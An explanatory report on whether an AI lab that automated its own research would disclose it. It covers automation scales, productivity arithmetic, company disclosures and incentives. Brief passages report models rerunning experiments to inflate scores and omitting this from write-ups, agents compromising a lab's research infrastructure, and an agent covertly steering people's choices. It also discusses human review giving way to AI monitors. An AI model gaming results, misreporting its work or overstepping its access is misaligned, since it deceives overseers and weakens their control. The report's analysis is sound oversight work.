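# Would the first lab to automate AI research disclose it? Incentives, precedents and detection

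## What would count as automating AI research, and what is there to disclose?

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do the work of building better AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. The leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now do this routinely. Research is fully automated when AI systems can develop their successors without human direction, execution, review or approval. If those successors build more capable successors in turn, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

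In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers still disagree about whether anything like this will happen. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where some participants expected rapid progress to very advanced systems and others expected a plateau. Both groups accepted that an explosion was possible. Toner and colleagues concluded from this that enormous acceleration could take place in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside it.

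Whether the first company to automate AI research would disclose it depends partly on what there would be to disclose, and that is less clear-cut than the word "automated" suggests.

### The work and the automation scale

A piece of AI research usually starts with an idea, such as a new way of filtering the text that a model learns from. Researchers design an experiment to test the idea on a small model, write the code, and run it on specialised chips. They then review the results to check whether any improvement is real or comes from noise or a bug. If it holds up, senior staff decide whether to include the change in a large training run, which is expensive and hard to undo if it goes wrong.

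Toner and colleagues sort this work by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and divide up the computing power. Research engineers write and debug the code, keep experiments from crashing and assemble datasets. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, lists more than sixty tasks for AI research alone and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The list is modeled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Anthropic has since used Epoch AI's scale to report on its own work, and the levels are now called AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The tasks in the right-hand column below are illustrations and do not come from Epoch AI's ratings.

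| Level | What AI does | A task at that level |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | A chief scientist approves a large training run without consulting a model |
| AL1 | Occasional small conveniences | A researcher has a model polish the write-up of a result |
| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | An engineer feeds error logs to a model during an outage and fixes the fault it points to |
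| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | Agents write the code for an experiment section by section, and a researcher assembles it |
| AL4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | A model trains a smaller model from a loosely worded instruction, and staff check the result |
| AL5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent watches a training run overnight, repairs it when it fails and restarts it, and nobody checks |

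The AL4 example has a real counterpart. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had handled the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. (Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a large amount of data.) Whether that was AL4 or AL5 depends on how carefully someone looked at the outcome. Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are quite subjective. This matters most at the upper end of the scale, because the levels there differ mainly in what people do.

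### Why there may be no single moment

Companies are automating different parts of AI research at different speeds. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes between carrying out research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. It reports that the companies have nearly finished handing execution over to AI and are quickly handing over review, with people looking at less than 0.01% of what the companies' internal agents do and other AI systems monitoring the rest. Companies are handing over decisions more slowly, and people still set the broad direction and approve large training runs.

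A company-wide average can hide much of this unevenness. Suppose people remain marginally involved in most of a company's projects, but AI leads every task, from the idea to the test, in one line of research, such as making training more efficient. That line is already a nearly closed loop, yet it barely changes the average. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to flag such cases separately.

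The final human steps may also become a formality without anyone removing them, as when a manager approves whatever the agents recommend. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had covertly been assigned to favour. A company whose managers approved every recommendation could still truthfully state that a human authorises every major decision.

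Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ slightly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as a system being able to design and develop its own successor autonomously, and adds that "We are not there yet". The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, applies the term to the full automation of the process, with no need for human intervention. Pistillo and colleagues require the agents to have both the capability and the authority to do everything. A company whose models could run the whole process, but whose staff still sign off on training runs, would meet Anthropic's definition but not that of Pistillo and colleagues, so it could choose whichever suited it.

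Epoch AI points out that an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, since AI would already be speeding up the researchers. A lab could therefore sincerely promise to announce full automation, and the announcement could still come too late to be much use.

### Capability, delegation and acceleration

Much of the confusion about how automated a company is comes from mixing up three quantities. Capability is what the models can do. Delegation is how much of the work the company gives them. Acceleration is how much faster progress goes as a result, and the acceleration factor is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. These quantities are only loosely correlated. A company may not give its models work they could do, because it does not trust them or has not reorganised around them. It may also delegate nearly everything and see little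 acceleration.

That second possibility follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes with several steps. Let *p* be the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by the time it used to take, and let *s* be how many times faster AI does it. Then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If automation makes 90% of the work 10 times faster, that part takes 0.09 of the original total time, and the part people still do takes 0.10. The whole then takes 0.19 of the original time, so it runs about 5.3 times faster, and people account for more than half of the elapsed time. If only half the work is automated, the whole can run at most twice as fast, however fast the machines are, because the other half takes as long as before. Automating 99% of the work at the same tenfold speed makes the whole run about 9.2 times faster. The large gain from automating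 the last few steps gives a company a strong reason to automate them too.

As Anthropic's models wrote more code, human review of that code became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure that around 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for human input.

By the same formula, the share of code that AI writes, a popular statistic, is a poor measure on its own of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose writing code used to take a quarter of a research team's time. If AI now writes 90% of that code instantly, the team's work as a whole goes about 1.3 times as fast.

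Even a good measure of staff productivity doesn't determine the acceleration factor. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research disputes Anthropic's statement that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the company was seeing, or about 40-fold. Redwood's own guess is that a 5-fold gain would be enough, and it reads a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about 8-fold. Under Amdahl's formula, which is a crude translation, these gains imply that staff labour makes up about 51% of the research process for Anthropic's figure, 63% for Redwood's and 57% for the AI Futures Project's. The required gains differ by up to eightfold because a process that is half labour and half waiting for computers can at most double in speed, however fast staff work, so when labour's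 share is only slightly above half, a modest change in it greatly changes the gain needed.

So a company can publish one accurate number and omit another. It can report that AI leads 26% of its research, as Anthropic did for August 2026, without saying which 26%. It can stress that humans approve every training run without disclosing how fast its research is moving. An acceleration factor measures pace but does not by itself show whether people or AI did the research, as with the independent evaluator METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period.

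### How near full automation is

Two tests from October 2026 give the best public indication, and at first sight they conflict.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had not seen the paper describing it. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work on one AI chip), no internet access and instructions to beat a strong existing baseline with a new method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That fell to 15% after Owen and Bye corrected for the method slowing down training and excluded improvements that came from luck. The remaining gain apparently came from older techniques that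 Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The write-ups were worse than the results. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats. Two newer models still did not match the paper, although their training data probably included it, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. A single test of one method on one problem is limited evidence, but it does show a model failing at research from beginning to end, including at reporting a null result honestly.

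*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something narrower, which is how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them when the problem is fixed. The model wrote no experiment code. It described each experiment to a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, and read the results. Each of the eight tasks had a budget of 40 hours on a single chip. At least two of the 24 human experts recruited for the study attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt was used as the standard. That standard took 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach a given score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost about $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert. The computing-time multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

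That is fast, but there are reasons not to use it to predict when AI research will be automated. The quality of the final results, ignoring computing time, has shown no such acceleration and doubles about every 14.6 months. Every task also came with a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth working on.

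Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 final submissions by models for originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the tasks may not have required any, and the result doesn't show that models cannot invent.

The two results are broadly consistent. Current models can work through a well-posed problem with a clear score more efficiently than experts and at far lower cost, but neither test showed a model inventing a method. The companies expect to close this gap soon, and according to Pistillo and colleagues, they are aiming for full automation between 2027 and 2028. Outsiders will probably find out late, because they test models that are on sale, while staff often start using a new model for research before its release.

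### What a company could withhold, and from whom

A company that had automated its research could keep back the model, the fact or the method, and each choice leaves the others open.

Withholding a model means not releasing it to customers. The company may still use it in-house (internal deployment) and may say openly that it exists. Concealing the fact of automation means not saying that AI now does the research, or how much of it. Concealing the method means keeping secret the techniques and data that would help a rival do the same, as most companies do with most of their valuable knowledge. A company could sell a model to the public without mentioning that the previous model had designed it. The documents that companies publish with new models would not necessarily reveal this, since, as Pistillo and colleagues note, they cover the model and not how the company organises its research.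 A company could also announce that it had fully automated its research but release neither the model nor the method.

Most of the disclosures outsiders ask for would show that a lab had automated research without revealing how. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, urges governments to require reports on the extent of automation, the pace of progress, the allocation of research spending and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. More detailed disclosures could reveal some of the method, though. A table of automation levels for every category of task, which Pistillo and colleagues would like to see, would also show competitors where automation had worked and where it had not.

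It matters, too, who hears. The possible audiences are:

- the public, including journalists and independent researchers, who can only use what a company says openly;
- investors, who want to know whether the company has a lead and what it is worth;
- governments, which could receive a confidential report and have powers to act on it;
- outside evaluators, who may see internal data on condition that they do not repeat all of it;
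- rivals, who would learn that full automation is possible and perhaps something about how.

A company will usually want to keep its progress secret from rivals, although Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for several labs to slow down together, which could hardly work unless they shared some information. A public statement reaches rivals at the same time as everyone else. A private report to a government need not reach them, which is why Pistillo and colleagues suggest confidential reporting as one route. A company could then disclose a milestone to a government without the public knowing about it.

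## What have AI companies disclosed so far?

No company has announced that it has fully automated its research. Several have published evidence of partial automation, most of it since the start of 2026 and nearly all of it voluntarily.

### The first statements

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google had already used internally for about a year. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. One resulting program assigned jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovered, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. Another change sped up part of Gemini's training code by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These gains were small, but they meant that Gemini was already helping to train its successors. Google published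 a technical paper on how AlphaEvolve worked, but did not release the code or say what else AI was doing in Gemini's development.

OpenAI disclosed its plans to automate AI research in October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman conceded that the company might fail, but the dates gave outsiders something to hold it to.

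In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and described it as "instrumental in creating itself". Staff had used early versions to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and interpret its test results. OpenAI disclosed this when it released the model, so the delay was probably weeks or months. It did not say how much of the work the model had done or how much time this had saved. The description would fit both an engineer pasting error logs into a chat window and an agent repairing a training run overnight, which are three automation levels apart.

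### Anthropic's figures from inside

By early June 2026, Anthropic had reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI.

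Anthropic qualified most of these figures itself. It called the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and it expected the true effect in March to be somewhat below the fourfold estimate. Anthropic also said that its leaders' higher public estimate of the share of code written by AI, 90% or more, included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covered only code merged into production.

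Other results involved AI doing research. The Next Web reported that nine Claude agents worked in parallel on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

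Anthropic also tested research judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of five months earlier. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the staff had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't show that the model had better judgement than they did, and the trend between models is more informative. At 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

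Most of these numbers were one to three months old when they appeared. The document included no estimate of how much of Anthropic's research, as opposed to its coding, AI was doing. Anthropic also did not explain why the models had become so much better at the work.

OpenAI reported in *How agents are transforming work* that median use of its coding agent in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, a steeper rise than in any other department. This shows that researchers had changed how they worked, but not how much more research they got done.

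### OpenAI's first deadline

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI gave an update on its targets in *Research acceleration*. It said that "according to our measurements" it now had its automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported "strong progress" towards the automated researcher and kept the target date of March 2028.

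Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's account "unusually granular". By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Before June the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time, but by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Very little of the agents' output was for high-level planning.

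OpenAI also reported unflattering facts about itself. In July it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it later restricted work on one model, Astra, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, and total computing use barely fell.

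It is harder to say whether OpenAI really met its deadline, because it never specified a test that the system could have failed. Its own data are mixed. Over the previous six months, agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. In November, OpenAI found that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

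None of this contradicts the announcement. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, and a system that sometimes completes three-day tasks "can" complete them. But a manager might not consider a human intern successful if they finished fewer than half of their half-day assignments without help. If OpenAI defines its automated researcher just as loosely in 2028, it could announce that milestone well before full automation, or well after outsiders would have wanted to know.

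### Anthropic's August snapshot

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic released figures for August in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that companies track how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. Campbell (2026) reported the figures on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

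Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means AL4, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the work Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time.

This was the first disclosure to come close to showing how far a company had automated its research as a whole. But as Pistillo and colleagues point out, it gave only totals, not the breakdown by type of task that would reveal a nearly closed loop.

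The date of the February figure also matters. The AI-led share of Anthropic's research rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, and the public learned of the whole increase at once, after it had happened.

### The threshold in Anthropic's securities filing

In November Anthropic made a more formal statement in its S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. The statement concerned a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

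Anthropic's position changed in less than three months. In mid-August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company stated in the public version of its risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the first week of November, it wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had done so. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

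Part of the change may come from using a different baseline. The August statement compared Anthropic's research with the same research done without AI, whereas the threshold compares the present pace of progress with an earlier one. A company could pass the first test and fail the second if, for instance, ideas were getting harder to find and progress would otherwise have slowed.

The phrase about expected progress is open to dispute. On 5 November METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress. Anthropic had a respectable reason to be more cautious, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration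 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. Whatever its actual reason, the wording allowed Anthropic to tell investors that it had reached a milestone without taking a position on how much AI was speeding up its research at the time.

Outsiders can use a published acceleration factor to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers now work, which the company has not officially stated. Cotra's calculation starts from the fact that capabilities grow through both better methods and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for capabilities to grow twice as fast, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they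 must improve 2.5 times as fast.

Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that rate would therefore take nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it initially took four to nine times as much, and would take perhaps ten times as much today because the easier ideas have already been found.

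Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold productivity gain. People tend to overestimate such gains, and Cotra stresses that the calculation is very uncertain. Still, Anthropic's earlier estimate that a doubling would take a gain of about 40-fold now looks much too high, as Redwood Research argued at the time. A company can report its productivity figures candidly and still mislead readers about what they imply.

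On 18 November OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* post (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". The ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays had risen from 3.1 to 5.7 in three months. OpenAI had also begun to report the results of its research, not just the effort going into it. The post included a capabilities index, and four days later OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which tracks how well its base models predict unseen text.

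### The other developers

Other leading developers have said much less publicly. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that for xAI's Grok models "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop", as quoted in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 of "glimpses" of the company's AI systems improving themselves, though slowly for now. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". MiniMax, a Chinese developer, said in March 2026 that its M2.7 model had taken part in its own development.

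Remarks like these are weak evidence of how far automation has gone. ABC News reported that some companies apply the term "self-improvement" to any use of AI in improving models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that self-improvement in that loose sense had been going on for years, since researchers already used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

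The company-wide automation figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite in their November 2026 survey all come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The survey includes none for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Those companies may have published figures that the survey doesn't cite, particularly in Chinese, but a policymaker comparing the leading developers today would have usable numbers for only two of them.

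### How late the disclosures came

| Development | When it happened | When the company published it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google puts AlphaEvolve to work in its data centres | About spring 2024 | May 2025 | About a year |
| GPT-5.3-Codex helps with its own development | Before its release | February 2026 | Probably weeks or months |
| Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | By May 2026 | By early June 2026 | About a month |
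| Agents' running time overtakes staff working time at OpenAI | Between June and mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | One to three months |
| Claude leads under 1% of Anthropic's research | February 2026 | September 2026 | Seven months |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research | August 2026 | September 2026 | About a month |

The delays have mostly become shorter since AlphaEvolve, which is encouraging, but the table can only show delays for work that companies eventually disclosed. It would look the same if a company had automated a line of research in 2025 and never mentioned it. A delay of one to three months also matters more than it used to. At the pace Anthropic reported between February and August, the share of research that AI leads rises by about four percentage points a month on average.

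### Whether the figures can be compared

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on agents, but outsiders cannot convert one into the other. OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 counts eight-hour units of agent running time per workday of human labour. That is about 46 agent-hours, or nearly two agents per researcher running around the clock. Anthropic's 30,000 is the number of agents active at once. To turn it into a ratio like OpenAI's, an outsider would need to know how many people work in research at Anthropic and whether an agent waiting for a reply counts as active. Whether waiting agents count could change the ratio several-fold, because Anthropic estimates that Claude's sessions are idle about 80% of the time.

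Running time is a doubtful measure even within one company. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By the same arithmetic, that is 110,000 agent-workdays. One such project could raise the ratio sharply without any change in how the company does the rest of its research. The share of code written by AI has the opposite weakness, because it can stay almost flat while research becomes much more automated. Anthropic's figure passed 90% by November, so it has almost no room left to rise.

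The closest thing to a common standard is a list of research tasks drawn up by an outside organisation, Epoch AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both now use the list, but Anthropic reports automation levels for its work as a whole, while OpenAI reports its agents' success rates for each category of task. If each also published the other's measure, readers could compare the two companies at least roughly. The automation levels would still depend on the companies' own judgement, and the success rates on how each company graded its agents' work.

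Each company has so far chosen its own measures, and each has uses for them beyond informing the public. OpenAI repeated its 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can do with its products, where the figure serves as an advertisement for agents. Anthropic released its August figures while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace of development, and it noted that the numbers would probably shift if companies coordinated on slowing down. These uses don't make the figures false, and both companies also published results that weakened their case, such as OpenAI's failure rates and Anthropic's test of the moments when its researchers had chosen well. But outsiders can't tell which measures the companies calculated and decided not to publish.

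### The fact and the method

AI companies have generally disclosed that they have partly automated their research, but not how. In its September post, OpenAI argued that it and its competitors should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and promised to remain transparent while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". OpenAI has reported in its posts that agents are good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, but has not explained there how it trained them to do it. AlphaEvolve is the main exception, since Google explained the system's design along with its results, but by then the system was about a year old.

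In practice, it is hard for a lab to show that its research has sped up without revealing its methods, because the best evidence may be the research itself. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could say when a finding depended heavily on redacted material. But Cotra notes that the redactions included METR's reasons for believing that AI was the main cause of the continued speed-up. The public therefore has an estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving but has to trust METR for much of the explanation.

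## What would a lab gain or lose by announcing it?

Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered nearly all of their automation figures, so they presumably expected to gain from publishing them. Disclosing full automation would bring larger gains and larger losses. Investors would pay more for the company, but rivals might work harder and a government might step in.

### Reasons to announce

A lab that announced it would have the most to gain from investors. The leading developers pay for chips and data centres long before revenue arrives. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported in 2025 that their valuations depended on investors believing they had a technical edge, which made hiding their best work costly. News of full automation could raise a valuation more than an ordinary product launch would, because a lab whose AI builds better AI could expect its lead to widen.

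Anthropic would have a strong reason to tell investors if it automated AI research, because it has told them that its future depends on doing so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the cash would cover about a sixth of them. The rest must come from future revenue, new investors or lenders.

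A lab could also use the announcement to tell customers that a model able to help build AI can probably handle an ordinary company's software. MiniMax marketed its M2.7 model in March 2026 as "self-evolving". According to Tom's Hardware, MiniMax claimed that the model had optimised the software around it and handled a large share of its own reinforcement-learning research, but the supporting tests were internal and nobody had replicated them. This pitch works best when the model is on sale. If a lab kept its best research model for itself, it would be advertising something customers couldn't buy, though the news might still help it sell weaker models.

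Labs also compete hard for researchers, who tend to want to work where progress is fastest. Transformer cites reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million. An announcement could attract researchers, but a lab that had fully automated its research would need far fewer of them. The announcement could also drive staff away. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

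A lab may also hope to influence policy. Officials who doubt that AI research is speeding up may find a company's internal figures more persuasive than a public benchmark. When Anthropic released its June figures, it promised to bring together policymakers, researchers and other AI companies to discuss how a slowdown could work. Critics suspect a commercial motive, since rules that slow everyone down can favour whoever is ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture agenda". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company rejects the charge.

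By September these efforts had not won over the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not, according to Axios. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI does want a law requiring companies to track their progress publicly. The two positions are compatible, but they suggest that OpenAI would rather describe its own research than have someone else check it.

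An announcement might also discourage rivals by persuading weaker competitors, or their funders, that they have already lost. There is little sign of this so far. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published figures that ought to worry the other, and both are still racing. A rival that believed the first lab to automate AI research would stay ahead forever might give up, but it might equally take more risks to get there first.

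Finally, a lab may want to warn people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's forecast that by the end of 2028 an AI system would more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself entirely on its own. Axios added that Anthropic's researchers thought the world should know that AI was already speeding up AI research. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its September disclosures, arguing that people need to know how AI is driving research inside the labs to have a meaningful voice in its development. This motive should be strongest at full automation, when the danger of losing control is greatest. But a lab could warn about AI in general, without giving a date or a figure, and still not disclose what it had just achieved.

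### Reasons to stay silent

An announcement could help rivals even if it revealed nothing about the method. Labs divide scarce chips and staff among many lines of research, and a lab that knew full automation was possible could commit to it with more confidence. The news might also provoke rivals into cutting back on safety work to catch up. Both effects are smaller if rivals are already doing all they can. Revealing the method would hurt the lab much more, which fits Anthropic's decision to let METR publish an estimate of its pace but to redact the evidence that could speed up competitors.

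Rivals can copy a model most easily when its maker sells access to it, because they can then train a cheaper model on its answers, a method called distillation. An announcement alone doesn't give them those answers, but hackers and foreign intelligence services would learn from it whose computers are worth breaking into.

Computing power is scarce, and chips that are serving customers can't be used for research. A former researcher at a leading lab made this point in an interview for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), suggesting that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. At that rate, a lab should keep its chips for research unless customers pay more than ten times what the computing costs. But talking about a model uses no chips, so the shortage gives a lab a reason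 to withhold the model, not a reason to conceal what it has done.

Labs may fear governments' reactions most, because governments can stop the work. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's Fable model to the White House, and that the government then imposed an export control. Amazon owns part of Anthropic but also sells competing models, so analysts disagreed about whether it was alarmed or wanted to hurt a competitor. Either way, the episode gives labs a reason to be careful about what they show even their partners.

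Anthropic has acknowledged that being open about risk may hurt it politically. It warned investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The company was already fighting the Department of War in court. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the department designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September an appeals panel upheld the designation. The dispute makes the fear of a hostile government less hypothetical,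 though it was not about disclosure.

At the extreme, a government could take the company over. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property but does not otherwise limit what it may take, including company stock. In Porcaro's simplest example, the government gains control of a company by paying $200 million for its 100 million shares, priced at $2 each.

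Suppose the company in that example had secretly automated its research, making its shares really worth $10. The owners would lose $800 million unless a court awarded them more. Fear of a takeover is a reason to hide a breakthrough from officials, but owners who expected a takeover anyway would want the market to hear about the breakthrough first.

The public could also react badly. People who learned that AI had replaced AI researchers might reasonably wonder whether their own jobs were next, and some would press politicians to stop the work. A lab could avoid that pressure by keeping the automation secret.

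### What AI researchers expected

The study by Field and colleagues is the fullest evidence of how researchers weigh these motives. They interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. According to the study's summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

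The detailed results are more evenly split. Twenty participants gave a clear answer about what labs would do with models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research. Ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or what the government did. Field and colleagues don't explain how these numbers relate to the 17, which may include people who expected labs to hold back some models and release others.

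They also counted how many interviews contained each reason. The last column of the table is this report's assessment, not the study's, of whether the same reason would affect a lab's willingness to admit that it had automated its research.

| Reason | Interviews | Does it also apply to admitting automation? |
|---|---|---|
| *For keeping the model internal* | | |
| Preserving a competitive advantage | 12 | Partly: rivals would learn that automation is possible |
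| Limited computing power | 10 | No: a statement uses none |
| Security and preventing the spread of capabilities | 6 | Weakly: nobody can distil a statement, but it may attract spies |
| *For releasing it* | | |
| Financial pressure | 10 | Yes: investors may pay for the news alone |
| Government intervention | 7 | Yes: officials could demand a report as well as access |
| Business model and culture | 6 | Partly: a company that values openness may favour both |
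| Value of specialised uses outside the lab | 4 | No: customers need the model itself |
| Secrets spread anyway | 3 | Yes: staff can leak a milestone as easily as a technique |

The reasons for release apply better to disclosure than the reasons for keeping a model internal do. The interviewers asked "Will organizations deploy these AI models? Keep internal?", not whether labs would admit to automation. A researcher who answered "internal" might still have expected the lab to boast about the model. Some participants mentioned a culture of boasting and insiders who leak milestones as pressures against secrecy. Participants generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public, not necessarily from government agencies.

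The sample is too small and selective to support a forecast. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found many of these researchers through publications and workshops on self-improving AI, or through other participants' recommendations. Field alone sorted the reasons into categories, and Claude, an AI model, classified each participant's overall position.

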